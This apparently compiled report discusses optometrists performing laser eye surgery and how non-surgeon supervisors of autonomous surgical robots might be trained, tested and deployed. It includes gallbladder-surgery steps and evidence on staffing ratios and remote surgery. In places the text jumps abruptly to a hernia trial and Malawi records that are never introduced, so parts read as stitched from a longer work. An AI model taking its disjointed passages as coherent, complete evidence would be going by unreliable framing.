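In the United States, the dispute over who may operate has gone furthest in eye care. Optometrists test vision, prescribe glasses and treat some eye diseases, but they have not been to medical school. Ophthalmologists are physicians who specialize in eye surgery. Oklahoma has let optometrists use lasers to treat glaucoma since 1998. According to the American Optometric Association, Vermont in June 2026 became the 17th state to allow optometrists to perform laser procedures, after Kansas and Tennessee earlier that year. Vermont's law takes effect for these procedures in July 2028.

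Laws that allow optometrists to perform laser surgery usually cover some or all of three procedures. Capsulotomy makes an opening in a membrane that has clouded after cataract surgery. Trabeculoplasty treats the eye's drainage tissue to lower the pressure inside, and iridotomy makes a small hole in the iris so that fluid can flow. None of them reshapes the cornea. In all three, the optometrist aims the laser by hand, and so is operating rather than supervising.

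States also set their own training requirements. West Virginia requires an optometrist to complete five capsulotomies, five trabeculoplasties and four iridotomies on living eyes while a proctor watches, according to the rules reproduced in *Scope State Licensing Requirements for Scope or Advanced Procedures* (Barcelow, 2026). Kansas requires quarterly reports of the new procedures and will publish yearly summaries from July 2027, according to CRSToday (2026).

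Opponents most often cite a study from Oklahoma that Stein, Zhao and colleagues published in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in 2016. Lucian Szmyd, a physician, attached it to *House Bill 349 Will Allow Optometrists to Perform Laser Eye Surgery*, his objection to a New Hampshire bill. Stein and colleagues used insurance claims to follow 1,384 eyes after trabeculoplasty. The procedure was repeated on 35.9% of the eyes that optometrists treated and 15.1% of those that ophthalmologists treated.

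The timing of the repeat sessions suggests that this large difference may have an explanation other than skill. Medicare's payment for the first session also covers normal follow-up care for ten days. Between days 11 and 30, 10.3% of the eyes treated by optometrists had another session, compared with 1.1% of those treated by ophthalmologists. Some optometrists may have split one treatment into two sessions, either from caution or to bill twice. The claims did not include eye pressure, so Stein and colleagues could not tell whether patients were worse off. Fewer of the optometrists' eyes later had glaucoma surgery with a blade (2.1% compared with 4.3%). The American Academy of Ophthalmology helped to fund the study, and the optometrists' association disputed its findings.

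British results are more favorable. *Comparative outcomes of selective laser trabeculoplasty delivered by optometrists compared with ophthalmologists* (Lee, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) examined 207 eyes at three hospital units and found no significant differences in vision, eye pressure or use of drops over two years. These optometrists worked in hospitals, and the study did not assign patients at random. *Optometrist-delivered selective laser trabeculoplasty in the HES* covers six optometrists specializing in glaucoma at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, each of whom observed ten procedures and did ten under supervision before continuing. Pressure rose sharply in 3.7% of eyes, but according to Optometry Times' *UK study reinforces optometrists competency in delivering SLT*, no patient's vision suffered permanently.

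Several American studies are too small to detect rare injuries. Eye on Optics' *Support for optom-performed YAG* (2023) describes 92 eyes that had a capsulotomy without a significant complication, so the true complication rate could be as high as about 3%. Brady objects in testimony to Vermont's legislature (*Procedure by Procedure Comparison*, 2026) that a study of iridotomy covered just two optometrists and 100 eyes, with one follow-up visit. Results from two optometrists cannot establish how well the whole profession would do.

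Ophthalmologists object mainly to the training. According to the material Szmyd submitted, the course lasts 32 hours, compared with a three-year residency, and about 95% of optometry students attend schools in states where they cannot legally practice these procedures on patients. The same material describes choosing the right patient and handling complications as much harder than firing the laser. A badly aimed capsulotomy, for example, can damage the artificial lens, and replacing that lens is more complex than implanting it was.

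The gap in hands-on experience with this procedure is smaller than those totals suggest. American ophthalmology residents must do at least five trabeculoplasties, the same number that West Virginia requires of optometrists. But the average resident does 14, along with 83 other laser procedures, and learns to operate inside the eye. The objection is therefore weak if it is about aiming the laser, but much stronger if it is about treating complications.

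Opponents also doubt that the laws improve access. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Expanding optometrist scope of practice did not reduce travel times* describes a study of Medicare claims from Oklahoma, Kentucky and Louisiana, which found that patients' travel times did not fall. In *FACT* (2025), the Ohio State Medical Association (OSMA) says that only a small fraction of optometrists perform laser surgery where the law allows it. Similarly, licensing people to supervise surgical robots would not by itself put a trained person and a machine in a remote town.

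### What these workers can do that a supervisor could not

Associate clinicians have shown that people can learn some operations without becoming surgeons, but not that people can oversee an operation without learning to do it. Every worker in the hernia trial could already repair a hernia, and so could have finished the operation if a robot had stopped halfway, which a person trained only to supervise could not do.

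In the records from Malawi, 77 (4%) of the 1,870 operations with a recorded procedure also involved repairing a ruptured uterus or removing the uterus. Those 77 women accounted for 10 of the 22 deaths across the 1,870 operations. If a robot could do only a standard cesarean, its supervisor would have to treat the patients most likely to die.

Optometrists are a somewhat better precedent because they rely on someone else to treat some of their complications, as do cardiologists who work without heart surgeons on site. Most complications of the lasers optometrists use leave time for eye drops or a referral to an ophthalmologist, but a torn artery leaves too little time for a referral.

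The evidence from Africa suggests a compromise in which the supervisor learns to do one or two operations by hand. Someone who could perform a cesarean and rescue one that goes wrong would need perhaps three years of surgical training, far less than an obstetrician. But a hospital with such a person has less need for a robot, so the robot would have to reduce complications, save time or make harder operations possible to justify its cost.

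Autonomous surgical robots would face cheap competition from health workers who are not surgeons. *Economic evaluation of expanding inguinal hernia repair among adult males* estimates that associate clinicians in Sierra Leone gain patients a year of healthy life for every $250 spent on hernia repair, compared with $411 for doctors. It also estimates that clearing the country's whole backlog of hernias would cost $108 million over ten years. A single console robot can cost a million dollars or more, not including instruments and maintenance. For a simple operation such as hernia repair, training more people to operate is almost certainly a better use of the money.

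A robot would not fix the other shortages either. Nepogodiev and colleagues report that only 28.6% of first-referral hospitals, the small hospitals that most patients reach first, have a physician to give anesthesia, compared with 87.1% of the largest hospitals. Power cuts affect 90% of hospitals in low-income countries, and staff sometimes operate by flashlight. An associate clinician can finish a cesarean that way, but a supervisor who cannot operate would be unable to finish the surgery if the robot stopped while the patient's abdomen was open.

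### The objection that poor patients would get second best

If rich countries kept surgeons as supervisors of their robots while poorer countries used people with less training, patients in the poorer countries would bear more of the risk. Neema Kaseje, a surgeon who works in a refugee camp in Kenya, told Africa Solutions Media Hub that "access alone isn't enough," because poor-quality surgery can make patients worse. Governments might also treat the cheaper arrangement as a permanent substitute for training surgeons.

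The usual reply is that these patients would otherwise have no operation. *Global Surgery* reports that in much of sub-Saharan Africa, general surgery is available only in the few city hospitals that have specialist surgeons. A woman in obstructed labor who cannot reach one of these hospitals may die, along with her baby. A riskier operation could be better than none for her, as it could be for the wounded soldier whom no surgeon can reach.

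That reply is much weaker for operations that can wait. A man with a painless hernia can often live with it for years, so a risky repair could easily be worse than none. It also fails wherever a health ministry could train associate clinicians for the same money, because then the alternative to the robot is a person who can operate. The reply is strongest for operations that are urgent and too difficult to teach in a few years, but autonomous robots are furthest from being able to do those.

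Commercial incentives make the problem worse. Dupont says that a medical robot needs a multibillion-dollar market to recover its development costs, so companies will probably design for well-equipped hospitals first. Poorer hospitals would then get machines designed for places with steady electricity and a surgeon nearby.

The hernia trial showed that a different qualification need not mean a lower standard of care. A health ministry could set the same limits on deaths and serious complications whoever supervises the robots, and publish the results, as Kansas plans to do with its summaries of optometrists' procedures. If patients did worse with robots supervised by the new profession than with associate clinicians operating by hand, the ministry would have good reason to stop buying robots.

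## What a new supervisory profession would need to know

Nobody has published a curriculum for people who would supervise autonomous surgical robots without being surgeons. Even for dentists, who already know how to place an implant, the skills needed to supervise a semi-autonomous implant robot "are not articulated," according to *Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* finds a similar gap in bone and brain surgery, where research has focused much more on what robots can do than on how a person can check them. A curriculum for a new profession therefore has to start from the four jobs of a supervisor and rely mostly on inference.

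Published proposals cover some of what a new profession would need to know. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues want surgeons to learn to supervise a semi-autonomous robot much as they would supervise a trainee, practicing on simulators and real tissue. *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), guidance from the Royal College of Surgeons of England, sets out how surgeons should learn to steer a robot. *The robotic PIANO* proposes that every automated function come with a declaration of its limits and of who is accountable for it. None of these addresses supervisors from outside surgery.

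### The subjects and the reasons for them

| Subject | Why a supervisor needs it | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy and steps of each licensed procedure | To notice that the robot has the wrong target, and to confirm that it has loaded the approved plan | Inferred |
| Signs of bleeding and organ injury | To call a surgeon while there is still time | Inferred |
| Positioning the patient and setting up the robot | A mistake here makes every later movement wrong | Published for surgeons and their teams |
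| How the robot perceives and decides, and how it fails | To know which errors will not set off an alarm | Published as a duty to declare limits; the teaching is inferred |
| Limits of automation and of human attention | To keep checking a robot that has worked well for months | Inferred from experiments on monitoring |
| Emergency stops, detaching the robot and first measures | To keep the patient alive until a surgeon arrives | Detaching the robot is published; the rest is inferred |
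| Communication, consent and incident reporting | To hand over quickly, and to let others learn from near misses | Published in part |

The comparison with a trainee is helpful but incomplete. Senior surgeons know how trainees go wrong because they were once trainees themselves. Trainees slow down or ask a question when they are unsure, whereas a robot may clip the wrong tube without hesitating. Supervisors would also have to learn how robots typically fail, which differs from one robot to another.

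Set-up deserves more time than it might seem to. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite research attributing nearly 43% of equipment failures in surgery to incorrect configuration and settings. In bone surgery, the most dangerous set-up error is bad registration, where the bone's position in the robot's system doesn't match its real position. If someone knocks a tracking marker after registration, the robot can cut in the wrong place while the screen shows a cut that matches the plan. A supervisor can catch this by touching a known point on the bone with a tracked probe and checking that the point appears in the right place on the scan.

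Robots that work on soft tissue depend on their cameras, and blood, smoke or a dirty lens can block their view. They can also misread a clear image. In *ProCut* (2026), a robot cut pieces of chicken skin along a line drawn by a person, who had also used the robot to pull the skin tight. Five of ten attempts went well, and the robot corrected itself in two more. Two failed because the software misread the image and one because it misjudged the state of the tissue. Chicken skin is thin and flat. *Feedback Matters* (2025), which describes a similar system, warns that the system may struggle with thick, folded or partly hidden tissue, and acknowledges that real operations mostly involve thick tissue.

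A supervisor should therefore learn to compare the robot's interpretation of the image with the image itself. A good habit would be to name a structure aloud from the unlabeled video before looking at the robot's label. Courses should drill such habits as well as lecture about automation bias.

*The robotic PIANO* proposes that each automated function come with a declaration of the conditions it needs, how uncertain it is, how it fails, how it hands over control, who may override it and who is accountable. The declaration for a robot that clips and cuts might state that the function works only when the camera shows two exposed tubes and no fresh blood. It might add that the robot holds still if it loses sight of either tube, and that a named surgeon takes over if the supervisor cannot restart it within two minutes. A supervisor could memorize these rules, and an examiner could test that knowledge.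 But a declaration can list only the failures the manufacturer knows about, and nobody has yet tested the review's wider framework in practice.

To take first measures inside the abdomen, a supervisor must steer a robot arm, and the steering itself may be easy to teach. *The Role of the Cardiothoracic Surgeon in the Age of AI* describes a study in which novices became proficient at basic console tasks after an average of 34 minutes of simulation. The same article estimates that surgeons need 20 to 50 operations to learn robotic heart valve repair. A supervisor who has to find a torn artery under pooled blood needs more than half an hour's practice with the controls, but perhaps much less than a surgeon's training.

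RCS England recommends that assistants repeat instructions back to the surgeon and notes that some teams decide before the operation who will do what if they have to detach the robot. A supervisor would also need a short, fixed way to tell an arriving surgeon what the robot has clipped and cut, where the bleeding is, and which arm must not move.

A doctor would still obtain consent for the operation, but the supervisor could explain how the robot will be supervised. Wu and colleagues found that patients wanted to know whether the surgeon or the robot would perform each part of the operation. A hospital that planned to operate without a surgeon in the room would have to tell patients that plainly. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* recommends asking patients separately about the use of AI in the operation and the reuse of their data, so that they can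 accept one and refuse the other.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues want hospitals to report near misses as well as injuries. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* adds that databases of device failures need categories for AI, such as a model whose performance drifts over time. If supervisors logged every time they stopped the robot, including needless stops, hospitals could calculate how often the robot errs and how often supervisors interrupt it needlessly. Hospitals would have to protect supervisors from blame for needless stops, or supervisors would stop the robot too late.

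### An autonomous gallbladder removal

No robot can yet remove a gallbladder by itself from start to finish, and SRT-H did only the clipping and cutting. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) timed each part of the operation in living pigs while surgeons steered the robots. Exposing the anatomy took about 16 minutes in the first pig and 6 in the second, clipping took about 4 and 3 minutes, and freeing the gallbladder from the liver took about 32 and 23. SRT-H has therefore not attempted most of the work that a supervisor would have to watch.

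The gallbladder hangs under the liver and gets its blood from the cystic artery. The cystic duct connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct and artery without touching the main bile duct or the artery to the liver. *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* (Rauf, Echevarria and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons do this safely. The table applies the surgical principles to a robot that performs every step. The division between what a supervisor could learn and what needs a surgeon is inferred.

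| Step | What the supervisor must see | What should trigger a stop | Judgment that needs surgical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing the ducts | The robot working above a groove in the liver that marks the level of the main bile duct | Work below the groove, no visible groove, or blood hiding the view | Whether inflamed or scarred tissue is safe to cut |
| Confirming the critical view of safety | Two structures, and only two, entering the gallbladder | A third structure, or a view that stays incomplete | What an extra structure is, and how to end the operation safely |
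| Clipping | Both tips of the clip, with one tube between them | A clip that does not reach across the tube, or hidden tips | Whether a wide tube is a swollen cystic duct or the main bile duct |
| Cutting | The blades between the clips, with nothing else behind them | A clip that slips, or another structure close to the blades | How to close a bleeding artery without injuring its neighbors |
| Freeing the gallbladder | The robot staying close to the gallbladder's wall | Bleeding from the liver, or bile on its surface | Whether the bile comes from the gallbladder or from a cut duct |

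*Exposing the ducts.* The robot pulls the gallbladder up and to the side to expose its duct and artery. If it pulls too hard, it can draw the main bile duct out of place and make it look like the gallbladder's own duct. One landmark, a groove called Rouvière's sulcus, is visible in about 80% of patients. For the other 20%, a supervisor would need to know other landmarks or call a surgeon, and calling each time would make calls very common. Learning the other landmarks seems feasible, but judging whether inflamed tissue can be separated safely is harder because surgeons learn it partly by feel.

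The critical view of safety is a check that surgeons introduced between 1995 and 2000. Before cutting anything, the surgeon clears the fat and scar tissue, separates the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that only the cystic duct and the cystic artery enter the gallbladder. *Cholecystectomy* (Lunevicius, 2022) recommends brief pauses during difficult operations to reconsider the anatomy. A robot could be built to pause at this check every time and stay locked until a person confirmed the view.

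A trained supervisor could probably learn to count the structures leading to the gallbladder, but identifying a third one is a different skill. Rauf and colleagues report that 8.9% of patients have more than one cystic artery, so a rule to call a surgeon whenever a third structure appears could lead to a call in about one operation in 11 for this reason alone. Counting also fails to catch some errors. The artery to the liver sometimes runs close to the gallbladder and can be mistaken for a large cystic artery. A supervisor who sees one duct and one artery would then approve cutting the artery to the liver.

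If the view stays incomplete, someone has to choose a bailout, a deliberate change to the operation for safety. *Emergency Cholecystectomy in Patients Classified as High Risk* lists conversion to open surgery and removal of only part of the gallbladder as bailouts. Surgeons can also insert a drain or abandon the operation. *State of the art in subtotal cholecystectomy* describes partial removal as the best choice when surgeons cannot obtain the critical view. A supervisor could decide that the operation must not continue as planned, but a surgeon has to choose the alternative and usually perform it.

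Choosing easy patients would reduce these problems but not eliminate them. *Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico* notes that surgeons also injure bile ducts in planned operations without much inflammation. The safety rules rest partly on expert opinion. According to Lunevicius, only 2 of the 13 recommendations in a 2020 guideline had strong scientific support. A license that required supervisors to follow the rules would be sensible, but nobody could say precisely how many injuries it would prevent.

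A supervisor would need to know that the cystic duct is usually 2 to 3 mm wide, though stones can stretch it to 5 mm. If a clip will not close it, the tube may be the main bile duct. This warning sign is unusually good for a supervisor who is not a surgeon, because it is easy to see and comes before the cut. A surgeon can sometimes remove a misplaced clip before it does lasting harm, but a severed main duct needs major repair. The robot should therefore pause again between clipping and cutting.

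If the artery bleeds, the supervisor should stop the cutting arm, keep the other arms still, press on the vessel and call for help. The supervisor should not let the robot place more clips in a pool of blood, because a misplaced clip could close the main bile duct or the artery to the liver. A supervisor trained to open the abdomen could also pack it, as surgeons sometimes do when they cannot control the bleeding.

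Freeing the gallbladder from the liver was the longest step in both pigs, and it comes after the most dangerous cuts, when a supervisor is likely to relax. The robot has to leave a thin layer of tissue on the liver. If it cuts too deep, the liver bleeds or small ducts leak bile. Bile also spills when the robot punctures the gallbladder, which is usually much less serious but looks the same on the screen. Rauf and colleagues report that surgeons drop gallstones in up to 36% of operations, mostly without consequences. A supervisor can't ignore every spill, because some bile may come from a leaking duct, but stopping each time would interrupt many operations for little benefit.

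Every step thus includes something a person could learn to recognize without becoming a surgeon, followed by a decision that a surgeon has to make. For gallbladder removal, a new profession could soon offer, at most, someone who can stop the robot in time and briefly control bleeding. A knee replacement leaves fewer such decisions because the anatomy varies less and the doctor has already approved each cut.

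### The roles that King's College London proposes

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, led from King's College London and published in *Frontiers in Science* in May 2026, sets out a future division of work. Surgeons would remain in charge of the operation, deciding how much autonomy to allow the robot for each task, supervising it and intervening when necessary. Scrub nurses would supervise assistive robots that hand over and track instruments, and circulating nurses would coordinate mobile robots that fetch supplies.

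The article also predicts new jobs. Robotic systems operators would combine technical skill with surgical knowledge and would calibrate and repair robots during operations. Integration engineers would make different machines work together, and data scientists would check how well the AI performs. According to the article, hospitals could retrain existing staff or hire new people, depending on cost, but retraining is likely to lag behind the technology.

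This published proposal, which nobody has tested, gives three reasons for keeping surgeons in charge: liability would otherwise be unclear, AI handles emergencies and unusual cases badly, and surgeons usually understand the situation best. The third reason is the strongest for gallbladder surgery, because of the decisions that must be made each time the robot stops. But today's surgeons understand the situation because they are operating. A surgeon who glances at a robot between other tasks may understand less than a nurse who has watched throughout.

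A mistake by a robot that passes instruments is much less dangerous than one by a robot that cuts. If the robot hands over the wrong clamp, the surgeon notices and asks for another. Supervising assistive robots would be a sensible first stage of training for a nurse, but a good record at it would not qualify the nurse to supervise a robot that cuts.

The article proposes giving information about the AI's options mainly to the core decision-makers, and showing other staff only what their roles require, to keep a clear chain of command. This would make shared supervision harder. It would also conflict with the hope, also expressed in the article, that AI will help nurses to speak up, if a nurse is monitoring the robot but cannot see its uncertainty, so whoever monitors the robot needs every warning that the surgeon gets.

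### Who could be recruited

No study has trained several groups to supervise a robot and compared the results, so the comparison below of possible recruits is inferred from the work they do now.

| Recruit | Already knows | Would mainly have to learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Anatomy, operating and rescue | How the robot fails, and how to watch it for long periods | Scarce, and loses manual skill by watching |
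| Surgical nurse | Instruments, sterile work and emergencies | Detailed anatomy and signs of injury inside the body | Many hospitals are also short of nurses |
| Surgical assistant | Anatomy seen from inside, suction and detaching the robot | The robot's software and its failures | Few in number, and needed at the table |
| Surgical technologist | Instruments and setting up the robot | Anatomy, injuries and the care of an unstable patient | Shorter clinical training |
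| Clinical engineer | Sensors, software and finding faults | Nearly all the clinical subjects | Has usually never treated a patient |
| Direct entrant | No relevant work | Everything | Longest course, and few other jobs if the robot fails commercially |

Surgical assistants look like the best recruits for soft-tissue robots. They already stand beside the patient during robotic operations and know what bleeding looks like up close. Britain's surgical colleges have a curriculum for surgical care practitioners that a course on autonomous robots could build on. However, there is little evidence on whether surgical assistants work as safely as doctors. *The robotic PIANO* cites a 2026 review that found only three studies comparing physicians with other staff as bedside assistants. The studies suggested that other staff might be more efficient, but the evidence on safety was inconsistent.

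Technologists might be a better choice for robots that mill bone, because registration and tracking matter more in that work and a surgeon usually has time to arrive. Engineers would be most useful advising several operating rooms, since they could find out why a robot had stopped but not whether the patient was in danger.

Direct entrants would have no surgical habits to unlearn, and a school could select them for their ability to stay attentive. But training them would probably take about as long as training an associate clinician to operate. A profession tied to one kind of machine would also be a risky career. The first supervisors should probably come from occupations they could return to.

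RCS England's rules for proctors are a good argument for recruiting surgeons. A proctor is an experienced surgeon who watches a colleague learn to use the robot and can take over, so proctoring is the existing job most like supervising an autonomous robot. The College expects more of the proctor than of the surgeon operating. Where a hospital has no suitable surgeon of its own, the College would require a visiting proctor to have done more than 100 operations with that robot and to have been a consultant, or senior specialist, for at least five years. The proctor must also know the operation in both its robotic and non-robotic forms.

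The College also objects to proctors who can only watch. Proctors from Europe or the United States may advise surgeons in Britain but cannot legally take over part of an operation, and the College says this puts patients in "great jeopardy." A supervisor who could stop a robot but not operate would be in a similar position. The comparison is limited because proctors watch beginners, and regulators should not license a robot that still performs like one. The College's standard is therefore most persuasive for a robot's first few hundred operations, and a hospital could relax it later if the robot's record justified that.

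### How surgeons learn to use robots now

RCS England divides robotic training into online learning, training on the device, simulation and supervised operating. It suggests at least 30 hours on a simulator or in a laboratory, with scores above 90% on every measure of dexterity and accuracy. A surgeon on a robotic fellowship should then assist at the bedside in 10 to 15 operations, while an established consultant should watch at least two. New consultants should do ten operations under a proctor, or five if they have completed a fellowship. A hospital committee then approves the surgeon to operate independently, and approval for one robot may not cover another.

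The College calls its numbers indicative because there is little long-term evidence, and it acknowledges that nobody has validated a system of accreditation. The guidance also concerns surgeons who already know how to operate. Ten supervised cases may be enough for them to adapt that knowledge to a robot, but a new supervisor would learn very little about unusual anatomy from ten cases. According to Rauf and colleagues, the cystic artery runs below the cystic duct in 4.9% of patients. Someone who watches ten operations has about a 40% chance of seeing this at least once. For a variation found in 1% of patients, the chance is about 10%, and a supervisor would have to watch roughly 300 operations to raise it to 95%. Supervisors would therefore have to study rare anatomy from recordings and simulations.

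Simulation also has weaknesses as evidence. *The robotic PIANO* describes a review of 17 studies, with 484 participants, of technology-based training in basic robotic skills. None measured whether trainees worked better afterwards or whether their patients did better. The tools examiners use cover hand skills, teamwork and setting up the robot, but none was designed to measure whether someone notices an autonomous robot's error. Software that grades surgeons by their movements would not help much in assessing supervisors, because a good supervisor may hardly move.

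### A test of supervisors

The most direct test would show candidates long recordings or simulations of the robot at work, with failures at unpredictable moments. Examiners would count the failures each candidate stopped before harm occurred. They would also have to count needless stops, because a candidate who stopped the robot every minute would catch nearly every failure. Nobody has yet tried such a test for this purpose.

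How many failures should the test contain? If a candidate catches a share *d* of failures, and each is an independent chance, the probability of catching all *n* is

*d*^*n*

If the examiners allow one miss, the probability of passing is

*d*^*n* + *n*(1 − *d*)*d*^(*n* − 1)

The table gives the results for supervisors of three abilities.

| Test | Catches 80% | Catches 90% | Catches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
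| 10 failures, no misses allowed | 11% pass | 35% pass | 82% pass |
| 29 failures, no misses allowed | 0.2% pass | 5% pass | 56% pass |
| 46 failures, one miss allowed | 0.04% pass | 5% pass | 77% pass |

A test with ten failures is too short, since a third of the candidates who miss one failure in ten would pass. The longest test, with 46 failures, is as strict with those candidates as the 29-failure test and fairer to good ones. It would last 46 hours if failures came once an hour on average. Examiners could spread it over several months of training, which would also show whether candidates stay alert on an ordinary day. Even one failure an hour is far more than a hospital should expect, so the test would still overstate how well candidates would do at work.

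A single score could also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 40 of the 46 failures were lost tracking markers and six were clips on the wrong duct. A candidate who caught every lost marker but missed half the wrong clips would score 93%. This candidate would fail under the one-miss rule but pass if the pass mark were 90%. Examiners should set separate standards for the few errors that can kill or disable a patient. They should also test what the candidate does after the stop, using a mannequin that bleeds and a surgeon who arrives several minutes later and needs a briefing.

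Each license should cover one procedure on one robot. Someone who can spot a bad bone cut has not shown that they can recognize a bile duct, and RCS England already treats competence as partly specific to the machine. A software update can also change how an autonomous robot fails without changing how it looks, so a supervisor should have to pass a short test on the new failures before using a major update.

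As an example of renewal requirements, RCS England suggests that surgeons repeat ten simulator exercises every two years, with a score of 90%, and perform at least 20 complex robotic operations a year. Surgeons who fail would have a proctor for their next two cases. Those who have not used the robot for more than 60 days would repeat the exercises or operate under observation. Surgeons who do more than 50 robotic operations a year would be exempt from all these requirements.

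That exemption makes sense for people who practice by operating, but it would be a mistake for supervisors. A supervisor who has watched 200 uneventful operations has had no practice at stopping a robot. The busiest supervisors may need testing most often, perhaps every six months, with failures they have not seen before.

Nobody would have experience of 100 operations with a new robot, which is what RCS England asks of a visiting proctor, so the surgeons who supervised the robot's clinical trials would have to train the first members of the profession. Recordings from those trials, including the errors the surgeons missed, would be the best material for the test.

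## Remote supervision and one supervisor for several robots

A hospital with trained supervisors would still have to decide where the surgeon should work. The surgeon could stand beside the robot, cover several operating rooms in the same building, or help from another hospital over a data link. The table shows who would do the four jobs of supervision in each arrangement.

| Job | Surgeon beside each robot | Supervisor beside each robot, surgeon covering several rooms | Supervisor on site, surgeon at a distance |
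|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Surgeon | Covering surgeon, who also answers when the robot pauses with a question | Remote surgeon, from scans and live video |
| Monitoring | Surgeon | Supervisor | Supervisor; the remote surgeon can also watch |
| Takeover | Surgeon | Supervisor stops the robot; surgeon walks in and finishes | Supervisor stops the robot; remote surgeon finishes by steering it |
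| Rescue | Surgeon | Supervisor slows the bleeding; surgeon repairs the damage | Supervisor slows the bleeding; remote surgeon can repair only what the robot can reach |

A surgeon supervising from another city cannot open the patient's abdomen by hand, as a surgeon down the corridor could. If the robot breaks, the distant surgeon can only give advice.

All three arrangements keep one person beside each robot. Having one supervisor watch several robots on screens would be cheaper, but that person would miss fast errors. Suppose a supervisor looks at four screens in turn, for five seconds each. If an error is visible for two seconds before it does harm, the supervisor has at most a 35% chance of seeing any of it. Sharing a supervisor would be easier if the robots paused before every irreversible step, because the supervisor could turn to whichever robot had paused. Someone would still have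 to be at the bedside to press on a bleeding vessel.

### When one specialist covers several rooms

American anesthesiologists often cover several operations at once, while a nurse or assistant trained in anesthesia stays in each room. This is the closest existing match to a surgeon who covers several robots. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) analyzed 578,815 major operations, excluding heart surgery, at 23 hospitals from 2010 to 2017. It used sign-in and sign-out times to work out how many operations each anesthesiologist was covering. The researchers matched patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital, then counted those who died within 30 days or had a major complication.

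| Operations covered at once, on average | Patients | Died or had a major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The last group had about one more death or major complication for every 145 patients than the first group. Both increases over the first group were statistically significant. Anesthesiologists in the first group already covered more than one operation, so these comparisons measure the effect of adding to that workload, not of going from one operating room to two.

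The study did not assign staffing at random, and a day when anesthesiologists cover more operations may also be a day when nurses are tired and beds are full. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* notes that the study left out operations in which trainee doctors did much of the work. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that others need to replicate the result.

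If the effect is real, it appeared even though every room had someone who knew how to keep an unconscious patient alive. A robot's supervisor could not stand in for a surgeon nearly as well, so sharing a surgeon among several robots might do more harm. But a robot, unlike an anesthetic, can often be paused until the surgeon arrives.

Surgeons also divide their attention in overlapping surgery, where a surgeon begins one operation before another has finished. According to *Ethics in the operating room*, trainees or junior surgeons stay in each room throughout, while the senior surgeon performs or oversees only the most important parts. In *Association of overlapping surgery with perioperative outcomes* (2019), Eric Sun and colleagues compared 66,430 hip and knee replacements, spine and brain operations, and coronary bypasses at eight centers. Physician's Weekly (2019) reports that 12% of them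 overlapped, and that death rates in the hospital did not differ significantly between overlapping and other operations. Becker's ASC Review's *'JAMA' study supports overlapping surgery safety* reports that overlapping operations took longer, but that complication rates, 12.8% with overlap and 11.8% without, were also not significantly different.

Harvard Gazette's *With two major exceptions, overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (2019) reports that patients already at high risk and those having a coronary bypass did worse when operations overlapped. A hospital that wanted one surgeon to cover several robots would therefore do well to start with healthy patients and keep a surgeon beside the robot for the others.

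Later studies of overlapping surgery have mostly been reassuring. Mathias (2019), in *Association of overlapping, nonconcurrent surgery with patient outcomes*, summarizes a study of 61,525 procedures at a single hospital, where patients returned unexpectedly to surgery after 9.8% of overlapping procedures and 10.1% of matched procedures that did not overlap. But Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, object that a study of 87,000 cases did not record what happened during the overlap or how well trained the people doing the work were. Training matters because a senior trainee can do much of an operation without help.

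*Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* supports their point. After adjusting for differences between patients, it found almost the same death rate whether trainees had a supervisor (8,309 operations) or did not (3,056). Hospitals probably leave trainees alone with the easier fractures, and the adjustment may not remove that difference. More importantly for robots, the unsupervised trainees knew how to operate. Studies of overlapping surgery show that a senior surgeon can safely leave a room that contains another surgeon, but the second arrangement requires much more than that.

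A surgeon called in partway through an operation also has to take over the case from someone else. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* pooled eight studies of operations in which one anesthesia provider replaced another. Patients who had a handover were 44% more likely to die or have a complication in the hospital (95% confidence interval 23% to 69%). Results varied widely between the studies, and long, difficult operations have more handovers, so the handover itself may account for only part of the increase. A surgeon called to a stopped robot would have less warning than most of those anesthesia providers did.

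### What remote surgery shows about distance

In remote surgery, a surgeon operates the robot from another hospital rather than supervising it, but such operations show how well a distant surgeon could take over from a robot that had stopped.

A surgeon first operated across the Atlantic in 2001, but connections were too slow for the practice to spread. As of October 2025, the FDA had not approved any device for long-distance surgery, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). In June 2025, Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Florida, removed a prostate from a patient in Angola under a research exemption. In October 2026, Patel operated on a patient 35 miles away, the first remote operation between two American hospitals. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) notes that a qualified surgeon was in the room with the patient.

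Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, report the first randomized trial. They assigned 72 Chinese patients who needed their prostate or a kidney tumor removed to a remote surgeon or a local one. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and all the surgeons had done more than 500 robotic operations. An operation counted as a success if it went to plan, without a serious injury, a change of method or a postponement because of the equipment. All 32 remote operations that took place succeeded, as did 30 of 31 local ones. The team postponed the other local operation because equipment had crushed a cable.

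The trial was designed to show that the success rate of remote surgery was no more than ten percentage points lower than that of local surgery, which is a generous margin. Local surgeons did not take over in any of the 32 operations, but the true takeover rate could still be as high as about 9%. The surgical teams judged success themselves, knowing which method they had used, and one researcher worked for the robot's manufacturer.

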